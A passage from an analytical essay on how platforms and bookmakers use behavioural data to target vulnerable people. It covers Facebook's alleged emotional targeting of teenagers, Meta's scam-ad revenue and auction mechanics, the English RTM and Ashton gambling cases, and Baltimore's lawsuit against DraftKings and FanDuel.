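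RNZ's *What's on your mind?* (2017) reports that the information came from millions of accounts in Australia and New Zealand. The marketing publication WARC quotes a passage on how moods change over the week: "Monday-Thursday is about building confidence; the weekend is for broadcasting achievements."

In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, Facebook called the article misleading and said the company "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". It said that an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads. Facebook admitted that the research had not gone through its normal review.

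Both accounts could be partly right, because an advertiser can still use anonymous data to decide when to run an ad. Suppose 10% of teenagers feel insecure on a Saturday and 15% on a Tuesday. A bank that moves 100,000 ads from Saturday to Tuesday reaches 15,000 insecure teenagers instead of 10,000, without knowing who any of them are. The 2013 advice to sell beauty products on Monday mornings relied on the same kind of pattern. If the bank used a tool that picked out individual teenagers as insecure, and was right about 60% of them, the same 100,000 ads would reach 60,000 insecure teenagers.

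The newspaper didn't publish the document, as Hamilton points out in *Facebook Denies Targeting Emotionally Vulnerable Users*, so outsiders couldn't check whether it offered the bank a weekly pattern or a way to find particular teenagers. Nobody has established whether the bank ran such a campaign, or whether any teenagers saw an ad because they were feeling low.

### A former executive's testimony

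Sarah Wynn-Williams, a director of global public policy at Facebook until 2017, told a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company could tell when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless, and shared this with advertisers (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). She testified that if a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, that was a good time to try to sell her a beauty product. In *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (Wynn-Williams, 2025), she added that this "emotional targeting" was widespread throughout her years at the company.

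In her written answers, Wynn-Williams cites 2016 Facebook marketing research on how brands could appeal to people's emotions, and a patent application for inferring personality traits, including emotional stability, from what users write. Neither is evidence that a girl got an ad because she had deleted a photo. Advertisers have long tried to appeal to emotions, and companies apply for patents on many things they never build. Wynn-Williams worked on policy, not on the advertising software, and was already in a bitter legal dispute with Meta. However, she had worked closely with its top executives and testified under oath.

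Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" and pointed to its 2017 statement, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state*.

That statement now looks less reliable. A week after the hearing, Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Meta about text messages in which Facebook staff discussed how to answer the newspaper. Joel Kaplan, then the vice-president for global public policy, asked whether they were unable to confirm "that we don't target on the basis of insecurity" or of how someone was feeling. Rob Sherman, then the deputy chief privacy officer, replied, "That's correct, unfortunately." Sherman may have meant that Facebook did target insecure people, or only that nobody could rule it out. Either way, the company's public denial about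 "tools" was narrower than the assurance Kaplan had hoped to give.

Chuck Grassley's office later obtained a draft presentation of a 2014 Facebook study of 1,000 people aged 13 to 24. It covered the emotional triggers that lead young people to spread brands' content, and its intended audience included agencies and brands. In a letter to Meta, published in *Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley Demand Answers on Meta's Emotional Targeting of Children* (2025), Grassley and two other senators argued that the study appears to contradict the 2017 denial. This argument is weak, because a firm can study what makes teenagers share an ad without being able to identify which ones are sad today. The senators' complaint about Meta's silence is stronger. They noted that Meta had not questioned the accuracy of the text messages, and in March 2026 Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) wrote that the company still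 had not fully answered them.

### Choosing an audience and finding one

A beauty ad could reach the girl who deleted her selfie in two ways. Facebook could group her with other girls who had done the same and let a cosmetics company target that group. Or the company could target all girls her age and let Facebook's delivery software determine who sees the ad and when. If girls click on beauty ads more often after deleting a photo, the software could learn this and show her the ad at that moment, even if nobody at either company had thought about selfies.

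Facebook's 2017 denial addresses only whether advertisers could select "insecure teenagers" as a target group. An honest employee could be certain that they couldn't, and still be unable to promise that the delivery software didn't show ads disproportionately to those teenagers. This is one innocent explanation for Sherman's reply, though the messages don't confirm it.

The safeguard Meta introduced after the newspaper article has the same gap. When Grassley's staff asked for records in 2025, Meta referred them to its updated policy on requests for new targeting segments. Such a policy can stop an employee from adding "deleted a selfie" as a targeting option, but it doesn't control what the software learns from clicks.

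### The trials of 2026

Three cases about Meta's treatment of young people reached trial in 2026. They were mainly about the design of its apps, children's safety and misleading statements, but some of the evidence concerned advertising. In New Mexico, the state's expert witness John Chandler told jurors that young users' attention was a "resource to be aggregated". He also showed internal documents suggesting that Meta went after 10- to 12-year-olds and young teenagers because of their higher "lifetime value", as Swift (2026) reports in *NM expert details Meta's zeal to 'acquire teens' in testimony*.

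The jury in that case found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed penalties of $375 million, or $5,000 for each violation. It agreed that Meta had made false or misleading statements, and that its "unconscionable" practices had taken unfair advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience, according to DRG News (2026). The second finding closely resembles Goodin's and Brenkert's idea of exploitation. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court (2026) then heard, without a jury, the state's claim that Meta had created a public nuisance. In August it ordered the company to pay $567 million to address the harm to young people, according to Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

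A Los Angeles jury awarded a total of $6 million against Meta and Google for harming a 20-year-old woman with products they had designed to keep her hooked, according to Claims Journal (2026). Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026).

Dozens of state attorneys general brought the largest case, which ended a week into the trial in a settlement that 51 attorneys general joined. According to the California Attorney General, they accused Meta of designing harmful features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers. Meta admitted nothing and agreed to pay up to $17.2 billion. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) describes the terms, which include a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers. Meta must also hide like counts from them by default and stop them from using filters that imitate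 cosmetic surgery.

The settlement also bars Meta from using data on children under 13 to target or deliver ads, or to optimise its algorithms. This goes further than the policy on segments, because it covers what the software learns as well as what advertisers can select. But it applies only to children too young to have an ordinary account, so it doesn't cover a girl of 14, though she may benefit from spending less time on Instagram and having fewer reasons to compare herself with others.

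Wynn-Williams's account is still the main evidence for the claim that the company sold access to girls who had just deleted a selfie, which none of these cases established.

### What Meta knew about scam ads

The evidence on scam ads is better, because Reuters saw Meta's own figures and the company mostly disputed how to interpret them. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* lists Reuters' 6 November 2025 article among the work that won its reporters a prize. Gulf Times' *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune* reprints the article.

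In late 2024 Meta's staff projected that ads for scams and for banned goods and services, such as illegal gambling, would bring in about 10% of the year's revenue, or $16 billion. Staff also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and that these earned Meta about $7 billion a year. If both estimates are right, scammers paid Meta an average of about $1,300 to show an ad a million times, and could make a profit by taking $5,000 from one person.

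Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents gave a selective picture and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive", because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the company had later arrived at a lower number, but declined to give it. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. The fall in reports could mean that users saw fewer scam ads, but people may also stop reporting when nothing happens. In 2023 safety staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters who sent users messages.

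Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. If the software's ratings are accurate, then of 1,000 advertisers rated 90% likely to be frauds, 900 are frauds and 100 are honest, and all 1,000 can keep advertising. A high threshold is defensible because a ban could ruin a small honest business. But a platform can take many measures short of a ban against an advertiser that is probably a fraud, and a high threshold for bans doesn't justify showing that advertiser's ads to the people most likely to fall for them.

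According to the documents, Meta's advertising system tends to show more scam ads to users who click on one, because it tries to match ads to people's interests.

### How clicks lead to more scams

In a simplified ad auction with invented numbers, a fake investment scheme and a shoe shop each bid $1 per click, and neither targets a particular audience. The platform multiplies each bid by the chance that the user will click, and shows the ad with the higher score. Every user has a 1% chance of clicking on the shoe ad, so it scores $10 per thousand showings. Three users differ in how likely they are to click on the scam.

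| User | Chance of clicking on the scam | Scam's score | Scam's score after a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 0.2% | $2 | $1 |
| Curious | 1.5% | $15 | $7.50 |
| Has clicked on scams before | 3% | $30 | $15 |

Without a penalty, the scam advertisement beats the shoe advertisement for both the curious user and the repeat clicker. Each click raises the platform's estimate of how likely that person is to click again, which helps the next scam advertisement win. The platform sorts people by how they respond, as the shoe shop did when it ranked customers by uplift.

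The last column represents a policy Meta introduced in 2024, which made advertisers pay more to win auctions if its software flagged them for possible fraud with less than 95% certainty. In the example, the penalty halves the scam's score. This protects the curious user, who now sees the shoe ad, but the repeat clicker still sees the scam. Fewer people see the scam, but those who do are the most likely to click on it.

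With the penalty, the platform also earns more each time it shows the scam. If the winner pays just enough to beat the other bid, the scammer pays $10 per thousand showings to reach the repeat clicker without the penalty and $20 with it. Meta's documents describe a similar effect, in which higher prices for the remaining scam ads would offset some of the lost revenue. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. The results support Meta's account of the policy's purpose, but fewer reports overall don't show whether the people who click most are safer.

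### Measuring who sees harmful ads

A click doesn't prove that someone is vulnerable, because some people click on ads for fake investments out of curiosity, while others are in debt and badly want the offer to be true. The Reuters article doesn't report how many more scam ads people see after clicking, or how the age or finances of those who click compare with other users'.

Reuters reports some checks on whether Meta removes scams. Police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its rules. The rest, which included ads for fake concert tickets, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Reuters also looked at five accounts that an employee had named in a report on the week's "Scammiest Scammer", and found two still active more than six months later. These samples are small and not random, so they are weak evidence about scam ads as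 a whole, and no evidence about who sees them.

An outside auditor could use pairs of test accounts with the same stated age and location to measure how clicking on scam ads affects the number a user is shown later. One account in each pair would click on five suspected scams and the other on five ordinary ads, and the auditor would count the scam ads each received over the next month. Any consistent difference would come from the clicks.

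To test whether delivery favours particular groups, an auditor could buy a harmless ad that looks like an investment offer and ask the platform to show it to all adults. If it went mostly to older people, the advertiser's choice of audience couldn't be the reason, though older people might have been online more when the ad ran. Test accounts have no debts or worries, so the auditor would also need volunteers who answer questions about their circumstances and share a record of the ads they see.

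### Responsibility without intent

Meta's software could show credulous people more scams without anyone at the company intending it. On theories that require intention, the company therefore did not manipulate anyone at first. But once staff had documented what the software was doing, leaving it unchanged was a decision, which Klenk's term "careless influence" describes well.

The documents also suggest how much revenue Meta was willing to lose to reduce the harm. In the first half of 2025, Meta did not allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to cost it more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. That limit included revenue lost from honest ads that the team blocked by mistake. Stone said it was not a hard limit. A document from November 2024 put Meta's income from scam ads with "higher legal risk" at $3.5 billion every six months. Even if the team had blocked only those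 ads, it could have removed less than 4% of them by value before reaching the limit.

According to the same document, this income almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". Elsewhere, Meta's staff expected penalties of up to $1 billion. The documents also said that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating the company over ads for financial scams, and that a British regulator had found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment-scam losses in 2023. If the staff's estimates were right, Meta could treat a fine of this size as a business expense.

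Meta aimed to reduce the share of its revenue from ads for scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from an estimated 10.1% in 2024 to 5.8% in 2027. At 2024 revenue, 5.8% would still be about $9 billion a year. In a later article on Meta's Chinese advertisers, Reuters reported that many new agencies were placing prohibited ads within months of a brief crackdown, and that by mid-2025 banned ads again brought in about 16% of Meta's revenue from China.

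Meta could keep the 95% threshold for bans but stop using people's past clicks to deliver ads from advertisers it suspects. It could reasonably object that fraud is hard to identify and that the same personalisation helps honest shops find customers. Honest firms under suspicion would lose some efficiency, but they could go on advertising. In the auction example, the platform would give all three users the average chance of clicking on the scam, about 1.6%. With the penalty, the scam would score about $7.80 for each user, and the shoes would win every time. Without the penalty, the scam would score over $15 and even the wary user would see it, so the platform would need both measures.

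Responsibility is harder to assign in the teenagers' case because little is known about what Facebook did. If Facebook gave the bank only a weekly pattern, it would have supplied the reason to advertise on the days when teenagers felt worst, but the bank would have decided whether to do so, and each could blame the other. *The Perfect Match?* (Helberger, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Reyna, 2017) explains how European data protection law deals with part of this problem. The law places duties on whoever decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how to process personal data, and requires them to be able to show that they comply.

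Under such a rule, a company would have to be able to show how it used a deleted selfie, and a senator wouldn't have to rely on leaked text messages. The rule would be less useful against the bank's Tuesday ads, because a chart of teenagers' moods by day of the week doesn't identify anyone.

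## Two gambling cases in the English courts

A British man who had given up gambling used data protection law to find out what Sky Betting and Gaming, the company behind the bookmaker Sky Bet, had known about him. He requested his records and obtained more of them by suing the company. The Guardian reports that he had lost £46,000 and that the data filled more than 2,400 spreadsheets. The courts call him RTM to protect his privacy. He won in the High Court in January 2025, but the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), and part of his claim is still undecided.

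The other case concerns Luke Ashton, who took his own life in 2021 after losing thousands of pounds gambling. His family sued Betfair, arguing that it should have intervened, and lost in the High Court in November 2026. The main issue in RTM's case has been whether he agreed to the marketing, while in the Ashtons' case it has been whether Betfair could have foreseen the harm.

### What Sky Betting recorded

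Sky held around 500 behavioural data points on each customer and updated them continuously, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court*. Its marketing team used this kind of data in propensity models. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling* describes a model that scored bingo customers on how likely they were to play side games. Another flagged "abnormally high activity customers" so that Sky could improve its offers to them.

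The team also tracked how customers responded to its campaigns, which created what the High Court judge, Rowena Collins Rice, called "something of a continuous feedback loop". A customer who deposits £50 after an email about a free bet looks like a good target for the next one. That may be harmless for someone who enjoys a bet on Saturdays, but a compulsive gambler's deposit may be a symptom of the compulsion, and the software still counts it as interest.

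The Guardian reports that RTM received at least 1,389 marketing emails in 2017 and 2018, an average of two a day according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025). The emails offered him bonuses and new products, or reminded him how much he could have won.

No court has decided how much difference the emails made. RTM says that the marketing led him to gamble and lose more than he otherwise would have, but the High Court left compensation to be decided later. The emails' effect is hard to establish from the records, because a compulsive gambler might have bet heavily anyway. SCL's *High Court rules on targeting advertising to "recovering online gambling addict"* (2025) notes that he also gambled with other companies. A randomised experiment could have measured the average effect of the emails, but not their effect on RTM.

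Sky also had a system for stopping marketing to customers at risk. Its models classified RTM as "high-value", but never as risky enough to stop the emails. Collins Rice found that a man of his modest means could not have reached the system's financial triggers, even when he was spending all the money he could get. Sky's witnesses accepted that some of the customers its marketing team valued most might also be those most at risk. The company suspended his account on safety grounds in late 2018 or early 2019, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1428* (2026).

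Collins Rice also found that Sky had used cookies, the small files that let websites recognise a visitor, for its direct marketing to RTM. The Court of Appeal rejected this finding. Sky used cookies to personalise advertising on social media and other websites, but the evidence was that it built its customer profiles mainly from their transactions. A bookmaker can therefore learn who responds to a free bet from its own account records, without tracking people across the web.

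### The High Court's three strands

British law generally requires a company to get consent before it sends marketing emails or places cookies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law that Britain kept after leaving the EU, says consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The company has to prove that the consent it got met this standard.

RTM argued that he had never agreed to direct marketing. He activated his account in April 2017 and received none for three months. Sky's records showed that he changed his preferences on 26 July, and the marketing began two days later. In spring 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect, Sky made its customers scroll through new terms and a new privacy notice. They had to tick boxes confirming that they had read and accepted each document, and then choose their marketing preferences. According to Sky's records,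 RTM ticked every box and kept his existing preferences. He remembered none of this, and said that if he had ticked the boxes, it was to make the material go away.

Collins Rice accepted that he had probably done something to start the emails, but she applied a three-part test and ruled that his consent was not good enough.

| Strand | Question | Her finding |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Did he understand and want what he was agreeing to? | No. He clicked without thinking about it, so that he could get on with gambling |
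| Autonomous | If he didn't understand, had he freely chosen not to? | No. His gambling problem impaired his choices "to a real degree" |
| Evidential | Could Sky prove either of these? | No. The ticked boxes were good evidence about customers in general, but not enough in his case |

The second strand mattered most. Someone who skips a privacy notice out of boredom has chosen not to know what is in it, and Collins Rice saw little difficulty in holding them to that choice. She thought RTM's case was different because he clicked through the notices under a compulsion to gamble, which the marketing encouraged.

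Collins Rice thought the 2018 process was good enough that most customers would probably make a proper choice. A few would still tick the boxes without giving the consent their ticks suggested, and in her view a company that chose to market gambling had to bear the risk of emailing them unlawfully. She said the decision might be finely balanced. She also limited it to RTM's circumstances and the period in question, because the industry had since changed its practices.

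### Why the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling

The Court of Appeal held that consent is judged objectively, by what the customer did and how the company asked, not by the customer's state of mind. Suppose two people tick the same clearly worded box on the same evening. One bets £5 on Saturdays and the other can't stop gambling. Both have consented on the Court of Appeal's test, but on the High Court's test the second may not have, even though the company sees the same thing from both. Neither would have consented on the Court of Appeal's test if the company had ticked the box for them in advance.

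Lord Justice Warby, who wrote the lead judgment, began with the wording of the law. The GDPR defines consent as an "indication" that "signifies agreement", which is an outward act. The four conditions also concern things an outsider can check, such as how clearly the company explained itself and whether customers could refuse without penalty.

Warby found the same approach in European cases. In one, a lottery website relied on a box it had already ticked. In another, a Romanian telecoms company required an extra form from customers who refused to let it store copies of their identity documents. The European court objected to the companies' conduct without investigating what any particular customer had been thinking.

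Warby also thought the High Court's test unworkable, because no sign-up process, however careful, could guarantee that a company had valid consent from everybody. A wine merchant would face the same risk with an alcoholic customer, and any business would face it with a customer who had been blackmailed into ticking a box. Warby doubted that legislators had meant to make rules that companies could not be sure of obeying. He added that the High Court had measured the "quality" of consent on a scale without clear units or threshold, whereas the law generally holds adults with mental capacity to their decisions, even irrational ones.

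This is a strong argument against penalising a company for something it couldn't have known, but it is less satisfying as an account of free choice. Collins Rice accepted that RTM wanted the emails and perhaps even craved them, and a craving is poor evidence of what someone endorses on reflection, in Frankfurt's sense. However, the same legal test has to cover every newsletter and loyalty card, and companies can hardly ask customers each time whether they endorse their own desires.

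Sky and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, both accepted that consent might fail if a company knew, or ought to have known, that a customer had a gambling problem. RTM's lawyers did not adopt this compromise, and the Court of Appeal rejected it. Warby reasoned that the customer gives consent, so whether it was given can't depend on what the company knew. Courts would also have to investigate both the customer's condition and the company's awareness of it, and the company might have to prove that it didn't know.

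As a result, a bookmaker can have valid consent from a customer whom its own files describe as addicted. But consent doesn't make everything a company does with personal data lawful, because the company must also treat the customer fairly.

The Court of Appeal also objected that Sky had lost on a point RTM never argued, namely that his gambling problem invalidated his consent. Collins Rice had devised the three-part test herself, and Sky had no proper opportunity to respond to it before she ruled.

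### What remains of RTM's claim

The reversal cancelled RTM's victory but did not decide the whole case against him. SBC News' *Sky Betting and Gaming data consent case to return to High Court* (2026) reported that the Court of Appeal had yet to settle how much the High Court should reconsider. The Court of Appeal put off deciding whether the July 2017 opt-in met the four conditions for consent, and whether the 2018 process produced valid consent. Sky accepts that how it got consent for cookies before the 2018 changes was inadequate.

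RTM also claims that Sky broke the rules on how much data a company may collect, how long it may keep that data and what it may use the data for. He argues that the data Sky held about him revealed a gambling addiction and so belonged to a category of sensitive information that companies may process only under extra conditions.

RTM's claim of unfairness could matter most to other gamblers. Warby suggested that using personal data might be unfair if the company knew, or should have known, that something had overborne the customer's will or compromised their ability to choose. A court could then consider whether the company had broken the gambling regulator's code. Because the test covers what a company should have known, a company could not protect itself by failing to check. But RTM has not argued this. His complaints of unfairness rely on what Sky's privacy notices told customers, so unless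 he changes his argument, the High Court may never decide whether using such customers' data is unfair.

Warby also mentioned that a ticked box might no longer count as an "unambiguous" sign of what customers want if they have told the bookmaker about a condition that casts real doubt on their ability to choose freely. Sky conceded that a gambling company can't rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis for sometimes using personal data without consent, to market to a problem gambler if it has grounds to know about the problem. The High Court did not find that Sky had such grounds in RTM's case.

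Some websites still present the 2025 ruling as good law. Direct Message News' *Judge rules sky bets marketing unlawful* (2026) did so four months after the reversal, and said operators could face compensation claims if the reasoning survived an appeal. The AI Incident Database entry records the ruling and the dates of the appeal hearing, but not the result. These pages are still useful as sources on Sky's models, but not on the law of consent.

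### Luke Ashton and Betfair

Ashton died in April 2021, aged 40. The month before, he had lost around £5,500 over about 1,000 bets, according to The Independent's *Betfair 'failed to adequately protect' gambler who took own life* (2026). His wife, Annie Ashton, sought £846,478 in damages. At the trial, the family accused Betfair of targeting a gambling addict and worsening his addiction, according to The Irish Times' *Flutter's Betfair unit targeted gambling addict, London court hears in landmark case* (2026). Betfair replied that its data had suggested he was in control of his gambling, and that the free bets it gave him were small.

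The family sued in negligence. To win, they had to show that Betfair owed Ashton a duty to take reasonable care, that it broke this duty and that the breach caused the harm. Earlier cases were against them. In *Calvert v William Hill* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that bookmakers owe their customers no general duty of care. CMS's *High Court dismisses claim against Betfair* describes how a judge followed that decision in the case of Lee Gibson, who had lost about £1.48 million on Betfair over ten years.

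The Court of Appeal dismissed Gibson's appeal in December 2025, in *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)* (2025). According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the judges held that Betfair neither knew nor ought to have known that he was a problem gambler. He had concealed his disorder, and Betfair had carried out appropriate checks on what he could afford.

The rule against a general duty has an exception. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Liability of bookmaker to customer* summarises a case in which a bookmaker agreed to a customer's request to bar him from gambling for a fixed period. The court held that the bookmaker then had to take reasonable care to enforce the bar. Such a request resembles Joan's setting that stops promotions after ten at night, because the customer makes it while calm, to protect against a worse moment later. The bookmaker also does not need to predict who is vulnerable.

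The Ashtons asked the High Court to recognise a wider duty, but Mr Justice Swift refused. Tupikova (2026) reported the decision on 13 November in *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair*. Andrews (2026) explains the reasoning in more detail in *High Court gives important judgment on gambling operators' duty of care*, published on the website of the chambers where two of Betfair's barristers work.

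The claim failed partly because the evidence did not establish that Ashton had gambling disorder, the psychiatric condition that his family said Betfair had worsened. Someone can lose a lot of money, and be very unhappy about it, without having the disorder.

The claim also failed because Betfair could not have foreseen a psychiatric injury. Swift held that an operator has a duty only where such an injury is foreseeable. He thought this would probably require either that the operator has notice that a doctor has diagnosed the customer with gambling disorder, or that the customer's behaviour is so extreme that it shows a total lack of control.

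The family argued that the regulator's rules supported a duty of care, or at least showed how much care Betfair should have taken. Swift disagreed because the rules address a much wider range of harm than a negligence claim would and are too imprecise for courts to apply in one. Parliament had also distinguished between breaking the regulator's code and being liable to a customer, and Swift warned courts against taking over the regulator's job. He also stressed the importance English law gives to personal autonomy, which counts against making bookmakers responsible for their customers' choices.

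Swift did not need to decide what caused Ashton's death or whether Ashton was partly responsible for the harm, so the ruling is not a finding that Betfair's offers were harmless.

Evans (2026), in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators*, reports a lawyer's view that the decision limits when an operator can be held to have known of a disorder. The decision does seem to leave very few such cases. Many people with a gambling problem never see a doctor about it, and those who do have an obvious reason not to tell their bookmaker. Behaviour showing a total lack of control may appear only after customers have lost most of what they had.

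### The regulator's rules

The Gambling Commission, which licenses operators in Great Britain, can act on weaker evidence. Under the Gambling Act 2005, one purpose of its codes of practice is to protect children and other vulnerable people from harm and exploitation. Bird & Bird explain that operators must have procedures for dealing with customers whose behaviour raises concern that they "may" have a gambling problem.

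Since 2023, after the events in both cases, the Commission's code has also required online operators to stop marketing and new bonuses from reaching customers who show strong indicators of harm. RTM needed this protection, but it depends on each operator defining strong indicators sensibly in its own procedures. An operator that looked only for large cash losses could still miss a customer with little money, as Sky did.

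Marketing to people who have asked not to receive it is easier to police. The Commission fined Sky £1.17 million in 2022 for sending promotional emails to customers who had opted out of marketing or had excluded themselves from gambling, according to Insurance Journal (2025). These customers had already told Sky what they wanted, so it did not have to infer anything about them.

The ICO reprimanded Sky in September 2024 for sharing people's data with advertising companies without their consent. Computer Weekly reports that the ICO found no evidence that Sky had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers. That finding concerned a few weeks in early 2023, so it doesn't settle what happened to RTM five years earlier.

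A penalty may change how an operator behaves, but it doesn't compensate the customer. Under the Gambling Act, a breach of the code doesn't by itself give anyone a right to sue, though courts must take the code into account where it is relevant. In Gibson's case, the judges saw no practical difference between the code's test and whether Betfair knew or ought to have known of a problem. This is debatable, because on an ordinary reading, a worry that somebody may have a problem comes earlier than knowledge that they do, and should lead to action such as a phone call or a pause in offers. If the two tests are the same, the code adds little to a customer's case in court.

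### Predicting spending and foreseeing harm

It seems odd that a bookmaker can predict which bingo players will try a side game but can't foresee that a customer will come to harm. The operators reply that signs of harm are unreliable, and Swift gave weight to how hard it is to identify customers at risk.

A bookmaker sees every deposit, so it can train models of spending on millions of examples, but it seldom hears about customers' debt, depression or family rows. Ashton placed 1,000 bets in a month, more than 30 a day, and lost an average of £5.50 on each. A well-paid football enthusiast could have the same record and enjoy the betting.

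In an invented example, a bookmaker has 100,000 customers, of whom 1,000 are heading for serious harm. Its model correctly flags 700 of them, but also flags 5% of the other 99,000, which is 4,950 people. Only about one in eight of the flagged customers is heading for serious harm. If the bookmaker closed all 5,650 accounts, it would exclude thousands of people who could look after themselves.

But the bookmaker could stop sending free bets to the flagged customers. The 4,950 people flagged by mistake would miss a few offers, and 700 people in danger would face less temptation. Marketing teams routinely accept this level of inaccuracy because a wrong guess only wastes an email. It is hard to see why a prediction good enough for sending an offer would be too unreliable for withholding one.

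One possible reason is that stopping offers to flagged customers loses money. Heavy spenders are more likely to be flagged, and offers to them bring in the most revenue. If offers bring in an extra £20 a month from each flagged customer, stopping those offers costs the bookmaker £113,000 a month. This gives it a reason to set the threshold high even if the model is quite accurate. The published evidence doesn't establish why Sky chose its triggers, but a company that blames noise should be able to show that it didn't choose its threshold to protect revenue.

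Some of the noise is also avoidable. If a bookmaker stops marketing to anyone who loses £5,000 in a month, a customer who takes home £1,800 a month could lose all of it without reaching the limit. A limit of 40% of income would stop the offers after £720 of losses, but the bookmaker would have to know the customer's income, and many people would dislike handing over payslips to place a bet. Gibson's case also shows that financial checks can fail to reveal a problem. But a bookmaker can compare a customer's current behaviour with their past behaviour without asking for documents. Someone whose deposits have tripled since the spring, and who now makes several a night, deserves a closer look whatever they earn.

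The difficulty of prediction can't fully explain the courts' position either. The law expects drivers to slow down near a school, although the chance of hitting a child on any one journey is far smaller than one in eight. But the pedestrian has not agreed to the risk, while the gambler has chosen to bet. The courts' position seems to rest more on respect for that choice than on the difficulty of prediction.

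Autonomy is a good reason not to make bookmakers stop adults from gambling, but a much weaker reason to let them send free bets to people they have grounds to think are in trouble. Withholding a free bet, like not sending Joan the countdown, doesn't override anyone's choice. A court could recognise a duty not to encourage these customers to gamble without making bookmakers their guardians. It would still have to decide how much evidence of trouble is enough to create the duty, and a claimant would have to prove that the encouragement caused the harm.

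The two rulings also affect whether a company has reason to find out about a customer's addiction. A bookmaker's knowledge of an addiction makes no difference to whether the customer has consented. In negligence, knowing about a diagnosis can create a duty that the bookmaker would not otherwise have, so it may prefer not to ask. The Commission's rules counter this incentive by requiring operators to look for signs of harm and act on them. A finding that marketing is unfair when the company should have known about an addiction would also give companies a reason to look. The court would then have to decide what Sky should have noticed in 500 constantly updated data points about a man who was spending all the money he could get.

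## Baltimore's lawsuit against DraftKings and FanDuel

On 3 April 2025 the city of Baltimore sued DraftKings and FanDuel, the leading online sports betting companies in the United States. The city accuses them of using betting data to find people with gambling problems and encouraging them to bet. FanDuel's parent company, Flutter, also owns Sky Bet and Betfair, the companies involved in the English cases of RTM and Luke Ashton, but the courts did not find conduct this deliberate in either case.

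### What the city alleges

The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2025) starts with the companies' sign-up offers. In March 2025, a new customer of either company who bet $5 got $150 in "bonus bets". The customer had to use these within seven days, in bets of at most $25, so using all $150 took at least six more bets. DraftKings generally pays out the winnings from a bonus bet but not the stake. At even odds, a winning $25 bet returns $50 if the customer staked cash and $25 if it was a bonus bet, so someone who wins half the time gets about $75 from the $150.

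The city alleges that the companies then estimate each customer's "lifetime value", the total income they can expect from that person, based on how often and how much the customer bets and what the customer does after losing. Some of these measures are also signs of gambling disorder. One classic symptom is loss chasing, which means continuing to bet to win back losses. The city alleges that both companies track it to identify "engaged" players.

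The most active customers get a personal host, who can allegedly see their betting as it happens and send them credit. In a job advertisement, DraftKings asked hosts to bring in revenue through "strong, authentic, and trusted player relationships". Kavita Fisher, a psychiatrist who lost $400,000 on gambling apps, told the Wall Street Journal that she emailed her DraftKings host to say she was doing terribly and wanted to try a different game or quit. She also asked for "some VIP love". The host added $500 to her account and wrote, "Hope you can get hot." A FanDuel customer, Jordan Holt, said his representative texted him about a $200 bonus when he was trying to quit and had gone days without betting.

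These accounts are troubling, but they don't show that a model picked Fisher or Holt because of a gambling problem. The complaint offers less evidence on that point. The city alleges that the companies track loss chasing, but it does so "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things their client believes but can't yet prove. The supporting footnote cites a software supplier's general guide to performance measures for gambling firms. The complaint also describes how a different company, Sky Bet, recorded 186 attributes of each bettor.

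More evidence comes from professional gamblers, who try to look like addicts because bookmakers restrict customers who win too much. One set up a program that opens his account in the small hours, between 2 and 4 am, so that he looks like someone whose betting keeps him awake. A second gambler asks to take money out, then cancels the request. If these tricks work, the bookmakers' software favours customers who show signs of compulsion. It may do so only because people who behave like this usually lose, and not because anyone designed it to look for addicts, but a real addict would get the same offers either way.

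### The companies' defence and the dispute over courts

Gambling Harm's *DraftKings, FanDuel Fight To Keep Baltimore Lawsuit In Federal Court* reports that the companies "vigorously dispute" the city's account of the facts. They point out that Baltimore passed its consumer protection ordinance in 2023, after Maryland had legalised sports betting. They argue that if the city wins, bookmakers will face one standard in Baltimore and another in the rest of the state. This is a fair practical objection, since Maryland already licenses and regulates the companies.

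So far the two sides have mostly fought over which court should hear the case. The companies moved it to federal court, and in November 2025 Judge Stephanie Gallagher sent it back. The Daily Record's *Baltimore's lawsuit against DraftKings sent back to state court* (2025) quotes her view that the companies were asking a federal court "to put its thumb on the scale". She thought Maryland's courts should decide first what "unfair" and "deceptive" mean in online gambling.

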